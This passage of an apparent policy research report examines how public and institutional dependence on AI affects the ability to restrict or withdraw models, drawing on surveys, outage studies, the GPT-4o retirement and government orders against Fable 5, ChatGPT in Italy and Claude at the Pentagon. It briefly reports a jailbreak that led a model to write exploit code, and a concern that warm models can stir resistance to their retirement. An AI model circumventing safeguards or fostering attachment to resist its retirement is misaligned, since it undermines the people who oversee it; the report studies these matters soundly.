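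Even a good regression would not establish whether using AI reduces support for rules, because people who already like AI and dislike regulation may choose to use it more. The Annenberg survey includes two interviews with each of 1,241 people, so researchers could run a better test by checking whether those who began to use AI more also became less keen on rules. This test would be imperfect because people describe their own use inconsistently. The correlation between their two answers was 0.66, where 1 means perfect agreement.

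A survey experiment could test whether describing AI as a utility changes support for safety rules. Researchers could tell a random half of their sample that AI has become a utility like electricity, tell the other half nothing, and then ask everyone about the same rules. Because the halves are chosen at random, any reliable difference in their answers must come from the message. If about 65% of people support a rule, detecting a change of 5 points would take about 1,400 people in each half. The researchers would have to ask about a safety test and a shutdown separately, because calling AI a utility could raise support for the test and lower it for the shutdown.

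### Useful, needed or hard to give up

Chatbot users are more likely to report practical benefits than greater happiness. Among users in the Pew Research Center survey, 61% said chatbots help their productivity and 58% said they help them stay informed. Only 16% thought chatbots made them happier, while 74% saw no effect on their happiness. A little over a third enjoyed using them a great deal or a fair amount.

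How useful people find AI is a poor measure of how much they feel they rely on it, because a product can save time every day and still be easy to replace. Figures from Rutgers come closer to measuring reliance. They show that 44% of employed adults use AI for work, and 31% say their job requires it. Such a requirement makes AI necessary for keeping the job, at least for now, but it may reflect what the employer wants more than what the worker needs, and an employee who resents having to use a chatbot might be glad if the government withdrew it.

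In an August 2026 survey, 74% of workers said they feared dependence on AI more than falling behind, but this is weak evidence of actual reliance. A marketing company commissioned the survey, and such companies often use striking numbers to attract press coverage. The question also made people choose between two fears, so someone who worried little about either could still count toward the 74%. And a worker who fears becoming dependent may not be dependent yet.

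Better questions exist for older technologies. In 2006 and January 2014, the Pew Research Center asked Americans how hard it would be to give up various devices and services. The share of internet users who said the internet would be very hard to give up rose from 38% to 53%. The equivalent share among cell phone owners rose from 43% to 49% for their cell phones, while among people with a landline it fell from 48% to 28% for their landlines. Many people now had a cell phone as a substitute for a landline, though the telephone network had not become less important over those eight years.

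Of those who would find it very hard to give up the internet, 61% said this was because being online was essential for their job or for other reasons, and about 30% said it was because they simply enjoyed it. These answers separate need from enjoyment, which Culpepper and Thelen treat as different sources of political support.

The questions the center published from its February 2026 survey include no similar question about chatbots, nor do Annenberg's. Without one, it is impossible to say whether chatbots are closer to the internet of 2006 or that of 2014. Use alone is a poor guide to reliance. By 2018 most Americans used social media, yet 59% of its users told the center that it would not be hard to give up.

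A survey question about reliance on chatbots would need careful wording. "How hard would it be to give up ChatGPT?" measures attachment to one product when rivals remain, so it is relevant to the withdrawal of a single model. "How hard would it be to give up all AI tools?" is relevant to a general shutdown, but many people would probably find it much harder to answer because they do not know which of the services they use contain AI. Researchers can also ask how much money people would want in return for losing access, which forces respondents to weigh the loss against something else.

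### When a restriction becomes real

People who support a rule in a survey may picture it restricting somebody else. A voter who favors a federal power to block risky systems might be thinking of an unknown program that designs viruses, and be surprised that the power covers the AI assistant she uses at work. Support can also fade as a restriction comes closer to taking effect, as it did with the TikTok ban.

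But opinion on a concrete proposal sometimes moves toward restriction. Between the two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys in 2026, opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% to 61%, while the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI hardly changed. Opposition rose by almost the same amount among people who answered both surveys, so a change in who answered cannot explain the increase. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centers had become a prominent issue in several election campaigns by the autumn. A dispute over a chatbot could move opinion just as quickly, in either direction.

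Polls also do not measure how likely people on each side are to contact their legislators. Suppose that 60% of adults support the withdrawal of a model, but only one in a hundred of these supporters would tell a legislator, while 10% of adults would be badly affected and half of them would complain. Legislators would hear from 5% of adults against the withdrawal and 0.6% in favor, a ratio of more than eight to one, even though a poll would show majority support.

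Polls are even weaker evidence of how people will vote. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters call it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But it is easy to call an issue important when a pollster names it, and the same voters might say as much about roads or crime. A harder test is to ask people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list, or to make them choose between candidates who differ on AI and on other matters such as taxes.

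Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) used commercial voter files to identify people who vote, and found them more favorable to AI regulation than non-voters. This is some evidence that politicians have an electoral reason to heed public support for rules.

People who support AI rules may still have no clear way to vote for them. In the September survey by AP-NORC, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", a larger share than in any other area. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI have little reason to choose between them on that issue, however strongly they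 feel about it. The small groups whose income depends on AI, however, can follow the details of a bill and reward or punish individual legislators for them.

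## Measured costs of losing AI: valuations, outages and retired models

The large surveys of 2026 included no question about how hard it would be to give up chatbots. Economists have come closer by asking users how much money they would want to go without them. Outages and retired models provide another kind of evidence, because people then lose AI whether or not they agree to it.

### The price of a month without AI

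In a willingness-to-accept experiment, researchers offer people money to give up something they already have. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports one that asked American users whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for one month, starting the next morning. Each person saw one offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and answered yes or no. The surveys covered 1,491 users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026.

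Together, the yes-or-no answers show how acceptance rises with the offer, though each one reveals little about the person who gave it. The economists assumed that the probability of accepting $p is 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b ln p)), and chose the a and b that best fitted the answers. The median value, the offer that half of users would accept, is e^(−a/b). They calculated the average by adding up the share of users who would refuse at each dollar amount from zero to $500.

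| Survey | Average per month | Median per month | US users | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $98.00 | $3.39 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |

In March 2026 the median user would have given up every AI tool for a month for about $11, but 12% of users refused even $500. Each refusal is counted as $500 in the average, so refusals account for about $60 of it, or roughly half. A legislator who heard only the average would greatly overestimate how much a typical user minds losing AI, while the median alone would hide the minority who mind very much.

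People have put far higher values on older services. In a 2019 paper, *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers reported that the median American in 2017 wanted $17,530 to give up search engines for a year and $8,414 to give up email, or about $1,460 and $700 a month. The comparison is rough, because a year without a service is harder to plan around than a month, and AI now does some of the work of a search engine. But the gap is so wide that a typical user in early 2026 probably found AI much easier to give up than search engines or email.

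Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of how much people valued AI. The median valuation was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent users with otherwise similar characteristics, and using AI at work added about $9.

These figures measure what people expect to lose, so they are closer to perceived indispensability than to dependence. The question was hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they would really lose access. The participants came from an online survey platform, so they may be keener on technology than other users.

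### Why the total is not the cost of a withdrawal

To get the yearly total, the economists multiplied the average monthly value by the number of users and by 12. The same method produced their earlier estimate of $97 billion for 2024, based on an average of $98 a month and 82 million users, according to *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025). The companies' US revenue from generative AI that year was about $7 billion, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). By this measure, users as a group would have lost much more value from a shutdown than the companies would have lost in sales.

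Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026. All the growth since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly. One small fall does not establish a trend, but it counts against the assumption that each user's attachment to AI must keep growing as the models improve.

The total is an estimate of what users would lose if every generative AI tool disappeared. It greatly overstates the loss from withdrawing one model while good rivals remain. Suppose a user values her access to AI at $124.50 a month and could get $115 of that value from a rival chatbot. If her usual chatbot were withdrawn, she would lose $9.50 of value a month and have the one-time trouble of switching.

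The survey offers some indirect evidence that the tools can replace each other. After adjusting for other differences, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who used several tools did not value AI more than people who used one, and that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude placed similar values on it. A direct test would be to offer people money to give up one chatbot while keeping the others.

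The total may be too low for a long general shutdown. Some of the people who refused $500 would want much more, and a year without AI could cost them more than twelve times as much as a month. People may also forget to count the AI inside search engines and customer service. The total also leaves out losses to businesses, and it doesn't subtract any benefit from escaping harms such as compulsive use.

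### What stops during an outage

An outage is a natural experiment because researchers don't choose when it happens. They can compare people's behavior while a service is down with their behavior at similar times when it works. Most outages affect one provider, so they resemble a brief withdrawal of one company's models more than a shutdown of all AI.

The best-known study of this kind, Cheng, Lin and Zhao's *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (2025), found that stock trading volume fell when ChatGPT was down. Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* reports a drop of about 6% on the New York Stock Exchange during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news, which suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news and delayed or skipped trades when they couldn't. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT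 can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that small investors' trades began to follow the mood of AI analyses soon after ChatGPT's release, but stopped doing so during outages.

Only months after ChatGPT's release, some professionals already relied on it enough for its outages to show up in market data. But the other 94% of trading continued. Cheng thinks fears that an outage of one AI tool could shut down the market are unwarranted, because large financial institutions also use its competitors.

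A newer study by Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, follows the effects over several days. It examines traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain, who write programs that profit from small price differences and similar opportunities. The blockchain records when new programs are released and what trades existing ones make. Wu matched these records with outages at OpenAI and Anthropic and estimated how an eight-hour disruption affected the number of accounts releasing new trading programs.

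| Day | Accounts releasing programs, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 67% |
| One day later | 82% |
| Two days later | 66% |
| Three days later | 123% |

Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, although the margin of error runs from almost no loss to about 31%. The second dip may reflect programs still at an early stage when the outage began, and the rise on the last day suggests that traders finished some of the delayed work. The same traders' releases of non-trading programs hardly changed, so a general blockchain slowdown is unlikely to explain the drop.

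Programs already in use kept exploiting price differences at 99% of the normal rate. They must act within milliseconds, and a chatbot takes seconds to answer, so they do not query one before each trade. These traders depended on AI to build their tools but not to run them. The same could be true of many firms whose programmers use AI. If so, an order to withdraw a model would slow their new projects but leave their services online. The same order could interrupt service at a firm that sends every customer's question to the model.

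Losing AI doesn't always erase the gains from using it. In another case Wu cites, customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept working at their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it.

The effects people claim during an outage can be much larger than those measured. After Claude failed briefly in February 2026, a startup founder said that productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90%, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. No measurement supported the figure, but legislators would probably hear similar claims on the first day of a withdrawal.

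The measured effects lasted for days at most. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian programmers released less software for two business days after their government acted against ChatGPT in 2023, then recovered. But the effects of short interruptions may not predict those of a permanent loss. People can put off work for eight hours and catch up later, which they could not do if the model never came back. With advance notice of a permanent withdrawal, though, they would have time to find a replacement.

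### Four days without chatbots

Market data can't show how people manage without any AI. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent chatbot users in South Korea to work without chatbots for four days and write in a diary whenever they wanted to use one. Six were students, and the others included a software developer and an English teacher.

All of them got through the four days, but they took longer than they expected to find information, and some worked overtime. Others lowered their standards, including one who stopped polishing her emails to her professor. Several put tasks off until the study was over. A student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

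The participants also noticed benefits. They understood their work better and felt more strongly that it was their own, and two found that asking other people helped more than asking a chatbot.

The researchers chose people who already scored high on a scale of dependence, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary users. Four days is also too short for anyone to relearn a skill. Participants felt at a disadvantage because everyone around them still had AI. If a government withdrew AI from all competing workers at once, this disadvantage would disappear, though the slower searches and missing coding skills would remain. A country that acted alone would still be at a disadvantage to its foreign competitors.

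### When the rivals fail too

Rival AI services sometimes fail at the same time. In September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all failed on the same day, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). Shared suppliers can cause such failures. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, took down ChatGPT and other services. Users may also overload rival chatbots by rushing to them when one fails.

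Outages have become common. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the testing company Ookla counted days when complaints about an AI app exceeded ten times the usual level. Four major apps had six such days in total in the first three months of 2025 and 51 in the same months of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Between January 2025 and mid-October 2026, at least one of the 17 model developers that Wu tracked was having a disruption of an hour or more about 14% of the time.

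People kept adopting AI despite these failures, so short interruptions must be tolerable for many of them. Frequent outages may make a later withdrawal easier, because they give firms a reason to keep a second supplier.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most users. The company presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model, and users kept access to ChatGPT itself. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting online, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users within days.

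The quality of the new model did not matter to many protesters. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts on X from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, while 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users had named their chatbot and believed it could exist only in GPT-4o. They did not see a rival chatbot as a substitute, however capable it was, and few talked about moving to one.

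The way OpenAI made the change also angered people. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with about 15% of the others. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of about 57,000 posts by theme and found that OpenAI's response and trustworthiness came up in roughly 15% of them, about as often as people's own experiences with GPT-4o. A government ban would be at least as forced as OpenAI's decision, though some users might accept it more readily if they believed the model was dangerous.

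Users may have been wrong about what they had lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that OpenAI's newer models were colder and concludes that they were no less empathetic. It also mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, a developer could unintentionally create resistance to withdrawing a chatbot by making it warm and agreeable.

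OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and this time it did not reverse the decision. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates demand, since only paying customers could choose it, but most people had evidently stopped using it. The company had also announced the date in advance and kept GPT-4o available alongside its successor for six months. A government that withdrew a model for safety reasons could copy this gradual approach only if it could safely wait.

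The August protest is a poor basis for predicting mass politics. Lai's sample of posts came from 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. People who post under a protest hashtag are unusually upset, and they write for an audience. Their posts don't show how many silent users agreed with them, how many could vote in the same country, or whether any would change their vote over a chatbot.

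The episode is evidence that a small group can care enough about one product to organize in its defense within hours, without the company's help and despite a free replacement. Such a group can also win if the decision-maker can give in easily. OpenAI only had to restore a menu option to satisfy its paying customers. A legislature would have to repeal a law or pressure an agency, and it would also hear from people who wanted the restriction. The same protesters might have more success against an official who could suspend a restriction with a signature.

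### Dependence on AI investment

Even if every user could manage without new AI models, the economy might suffer if investors stopped paying for them. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the AI boom, while supporting global growth, was making the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, and more than twice the previous year's amount.

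Bonds are only part of the exposure. The Bank put the total for six companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, at just over $4 trillion, counting both existing debts and promises such as leases, purchase commitments and guarantees (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). The companies may well meet all these obligations, so the total is not a forecast of losses.

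The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". For example, it is circular when a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's sales then depend partly on its own investment, and if the developer gets into financial trouble, the chipmaker loses a customer and the value of its stake in the developer. Lenders who cannot see these links may not know how much they could lose.

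A freeze would threaten the future sales that justify this borrowing. A hypothetical retired teacher never uses AI but has $50,000 in a pension fund, with 30% of it in AI companies. If a freeze cut the value of those shares by a fifth, she would lose $3,000. By comparison, at the median value from March 2026, a typical user would want about $138 to give up AI for a year. A rule could therefore do more financial harm to people who don't use AI than to many who do.

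Governments have reason to fear such a fall in share prices. It can come within minutes of an announcement, which makes the cause obvious to everyone. It may also hurt pension funds and banks, and later reduce tax revenue and construction jobs. A finance minister could therefore oppose a freeze for economic reasons, even without believing that people need better chatbots.

The Bank was warning about financial risk, not safety rules, so its report doesn't prove that governments will act this way. Not every safety rule would lower share prices, either. Investors might hardly notice the cost of a safety test, and withdrawing one model could raise the shares of its developer's rivals. A serious accident might also hurt AI shares more than the rules meant to prevent it.

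Financial dependence can also lead to regulation. In 2008 governments rescued large banks because they feared what would happen if the banks collapsed, and over the next few years they made banks hold more capital and pass regular stress tests. Those rules came only after a crisis had revealed the danger, and they dealt with the risk of insolvency, so similar rules for AI companies could make their debts safer without making their models safer.

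## Case evidence: when authorities ordered AI withdrawn

Governments have rarely ordered the withdrawal of a widely available AI system. The US government issued the most prominent such order in June 2026 and lifted it less than three weeks later.

On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released its most capable model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations for defending computer systems. Three days later, the government told Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

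### How the government stopped Fable 5

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traces the order to a call from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. On the evening of June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. The next morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. By Anthropic's account, they gave it 90 minutes at 1 p.m. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

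The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood the jailbreak to be the reason. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. It also argued that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

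Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. An administration official said that other models did not pose the same threat because none exceeded Mythos's level.

Customers could still use all of Anthropic's older models, as well as models from its rivals. The order still disrupted software that sent requests to Fable automatically. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that Vercel, a company that gives programmers access to many AI models, told its customers it did not know whether Fable would return. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might need new controls to keep foreign staff from using restricted models through internal tools.

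The order made no exception for allies. The ban covered British citizens, like all other foreigners, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. This gave foreign governments a new reason to avoid relying on a single American model.

### Why access came back

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

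Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and an older Claude model answered those instead. Anthropic promised government testers early access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

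Dependence is a poor explanation for the return. Fable had been public for only three days, so few firms could have rebuilt their work around it, and nobody had lost the skills they used the week before. By contrast, the users who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o had had more than a year to become attached to it. For most people, losing Fable was closer to a freeze than to the loss of a service, because they lost a recent improvement and kept everything older. Officials may have considered need when Mythos returned early to organizations that defend computer systems, but these were also the users the government trusted most.

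The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the government neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 had stated that it did not authorize mandatory approval of new models. This gave Anthropic a possible argument in court, but the company complied at once, and the government lifted the controls after weeks of negotiation, according to GovConWire. Legal doubt may have strengthened Anthropic's position in those talks, though there is no direct evidence of this.

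The technical evidence also favored Anthropic. In the company's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws that Fable did, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration of an attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed, by Anthropic's account, that they were extremely strong. However, Anthropic had told officials about the other models before the order, and they issued it anyway. By the end of June the company had also fixed the weakness, which gave officials a reason to change course without admitting a mistake.

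Bargaining explains the timing and the terms better than dependence does. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove points out that the risk of the government switching off its models could have hindered the sale. The government obtained early access to future models, which it had no clear power to demand. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

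Perez reports that OpenAI also delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month, under protest, at the government's request, although their agreements were only voluntary. OpenAI may have thought it risky to refuse after seeing what happened to Fable. A withdrawal made milder demands easier to enforce, as it had with New York's electric wires in 1889.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy had interrupted a popular chatbot, ChatGPT, over privacy three years earlier. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an investigation after press reports of a technical fault in ChatGPT on March 20, 2023, according to its later decision in the case, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). ChatGPT was then less than four months old.

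On March 30 the Garante provisionally ordered OpenAI, with immediate effect, to limit its processing of the personal data of people in Italy. It used Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets regulators restrict or ban data processing. The law firm Orsingher Ortu explains in *The DPA Suspends Chatgpt Service In Italy* (2023) that the Garante objected on two grounds: OpenAI had not properly informed people about how it used their data, and it had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models.

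A chatbot has to process what its users type, so OpenAI complied by blocking access from Italy. It also told the authority it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Like Anthropic in 2026, OpenAI responded to an order about particular people's access or data with a wider shutdown because it had no quick way to comply more narrowly.

On April 12, the Garante published its terms for lifting the restriction in a notice, *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had until April 30 to explain its data use, give users and non-users ways to exercise their rights, and identify a legal basis for training on users' data. OpenAI restored the service on April 28. Chiara (2025) reports that OpenAI's changes included ways for people to object to the use of their data for training and to delete their accounts permanently.

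The Italian regulator let ChatGPT return after OpenAI agreed to conditions on how it supplied the service, and it continued its investigation afterwards. Italian users' reliance on ChatGPT did not prevent the order or force the regulator to lift it unconditionally. But the regulator was dealing with a cooperative company that wanted to return to the Italian market within weeks. If OpenAI had left Italy for good, users might have put more pressure on the regulator to give in.

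Economists have used the episode to measure how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. They compared the change in Italian programmers' output with the change among similar programmers elsewhere, to cancel out anything that affected both groups alike. *Beyond Code* (2025) finds that open-source developers in Italy, who publish their code for anyone to use, were 6.4% less productive during the ban and returned to their earlier level afterwards. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* finds a two-day drop in software releases but almost no effect on activities that ChatGPT could not help with, such as adding members to a project, so a general slowdown in Italy is unlikely to explain the drop.

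An average loss of 6.4% could understate the loss for programmers who used ChatGPT. If only a third had used it and the others were unaffected, the users' output would have fallen by about 19%. But *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that programmers could easily get around the block and still had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The paper also cites complaints by Italian developers that ChatGPT had become "an essential part" of their daily routine; their work slowed, but most of it continued without ChatGPT.

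These figures don't show what would happen if Italy ordered the same withdrawal today. In 2023 programmers had used ChatGPT for only a few months and mostly asked it for advice or short pieces of code. AI agents can now write whole programs, so programmers who lost every AI tool would have to do far more of the work themselves.

### The Pentagon's attempt to replace Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a better test of dependence, because the military had built Claude into systems it used in wartime. The two had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had authorized for classified work.

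In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir, a defense software company that used Anthropic's model Claude in its products, whether the operation had involved Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, feared that Anthropic might cut off access during a future operation. Michael said the military's leaders realized they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*).

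Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to agree not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. It threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would stop military contractors from using Claude. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War emergency law, to compel Anthropic to supply an unrestricted version on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential (O'Brien, 2026).

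The second threat points to an effect that neither main hypothesis covers. Officials cited Claude's importance as a reason to remove the developer's own limits on its use. A government that cannot do without a model may therefore resist safety rules that a company sets as well as those a legislature proposes.

On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology and wrote, "We don't need it, we don't want it" (ExecutiveGov). Most agencies had to stop at once (Werner, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Anthropic Ties Over Dispute on Military Use*), but the Pentagon and some others had six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also carried out the threat to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

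The military kept using Claude in the war against Iran, where it helped staff identify possible targets. In mid-March a senior official said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing it there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some federal leaders privately wanted to keep Claude and believed it was a major reason the United States was 6 to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for defense, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

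Removing Claude was slow partly because staff had to disconnect it from one system at a time. Any replacement needed security approval before it could enter a classified system. Scientific American adds that people who had worked with Claude for months had learned its particular mistakes and would have to learn those of the next model.

The six months ran out at the end of August. On September 10, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, more than a month late. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) describes the delay as unexplained, while a South Korean report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude.

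Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The military was now using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as models with downloadable weights. Sankar had an interest in saying the change went smoothly, since Palantir sells software that lets customers switch between models. Michael, who also had reason to present the change as a success, told reporters that military users preferred the new version of ChatGPT to Claude.

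One official, who was less satisfied with the government's AI tools, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the gap does not measure the difference between Claude and its replacements.

Courts disagreed over the legal basis for the action. In August a federal judge in California blocked one of the two supply-chain designations, as well as the order that other agencies cut ties with Anthropic. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which rested on a different law. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block military uses (Huamani,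 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Dependence delayed the withdrawal but did not prevent it. That dependence also gave the Pentagon a reason to act, because officials did not want one company to be able to cut them off. Michael called reliance on one model a mistake and said he wanted several suppliers on the same terms. If the Pentagon keeps them all in use, it should be able to drop one faster next time.

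### The three cases compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | ChatGPT in Italy | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior use | Three days | Four months | At least seven months |
| Substitutes | Older Claude models and rivals | Copilot; ways around the block | None for classified work at first; several later |
| Who lost access | All customers worldwide | Users in Italy | The military, and contractors on military work |
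| Legal basis | Export controls; exact authority not stated | EU data protection law | Presidential order and two supply-chain designations |
| Time from order to loss of access | Less than five hours | About a day | About seven months |
| Outcome | Returned after 19 days with a new safeguard | Returned after four weeks with privacy changes | Replaced by other models |

The Pentagon's withdrawal of Claude took the longest of the three, and Claude was the system that had been in use longest, as the Collingridge dilemma would suggest. It is also the only withdrawal that has lasted. In the other two cases, the authorities wanted changes to the product and let it return once they had them. The Pentagon wanted a different supplier and could keep using Claude while it worked on finding one. Its case therefore provides little evidence about an emergency in which officials would have to switch off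 a dangerous model at once.

The decision-makers also faced little direct pressure from voters. An independent authority acted in Italy, and the US executive branch did in the other two cases. None of the orders needed a legislative vote, and as with TikTok, a few officials could restore access without one. The Pentagon leaders who ordered the change ran the organization that would suffer from it, so they could judge the loss and plan for it. That would be harder for a legislator considering whether to withdraw a model from millions of households.

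All three orders also left people with other AI services, so they say little about a general shutdown.

### Stops in other industries

Perez describes earlier government orders affecting more established technologies. In March 2019, after two crashes, aviation regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before investigators had determined the cause. American regulators let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and pilots received new training. Airlines and passengers depended on air travel, but they could use other aircraft.

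Regulators can sometimes avoid a withdrawal by requiring a repair. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because of problems with a driver-assistance feature. The company sent the cars a software update, and all of them stayed on the road. An AI developer that runs its model in its own data centers can make similar changes for all its users, as Anthropic did with Fable's classifier. If the developer knows how to fix the fault, regulators can therefore make the fix a condition of supplying the model instead of ordering its withdrawal.

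The closest comparison to a freeze is the US Interior Department's six-month halt to deepwater oil drilling after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. A federal judge blocked the first order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous, so the department issued a second order with the same effect. Some rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Companies and their workers bore the main losses and so had a reason to fight the halt, while drivers could still buy gasoline.

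### How often the power to stop AI is missing

Three disputes cannot show whether dependence is usually the main obstacle to stopping AI. Perez examined 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms involving AI, and excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, nothing stopped the system. Private companies, regulators, courts and cloud providers accounted for most of the 241 stops, and automatic cutoffs for only 32.

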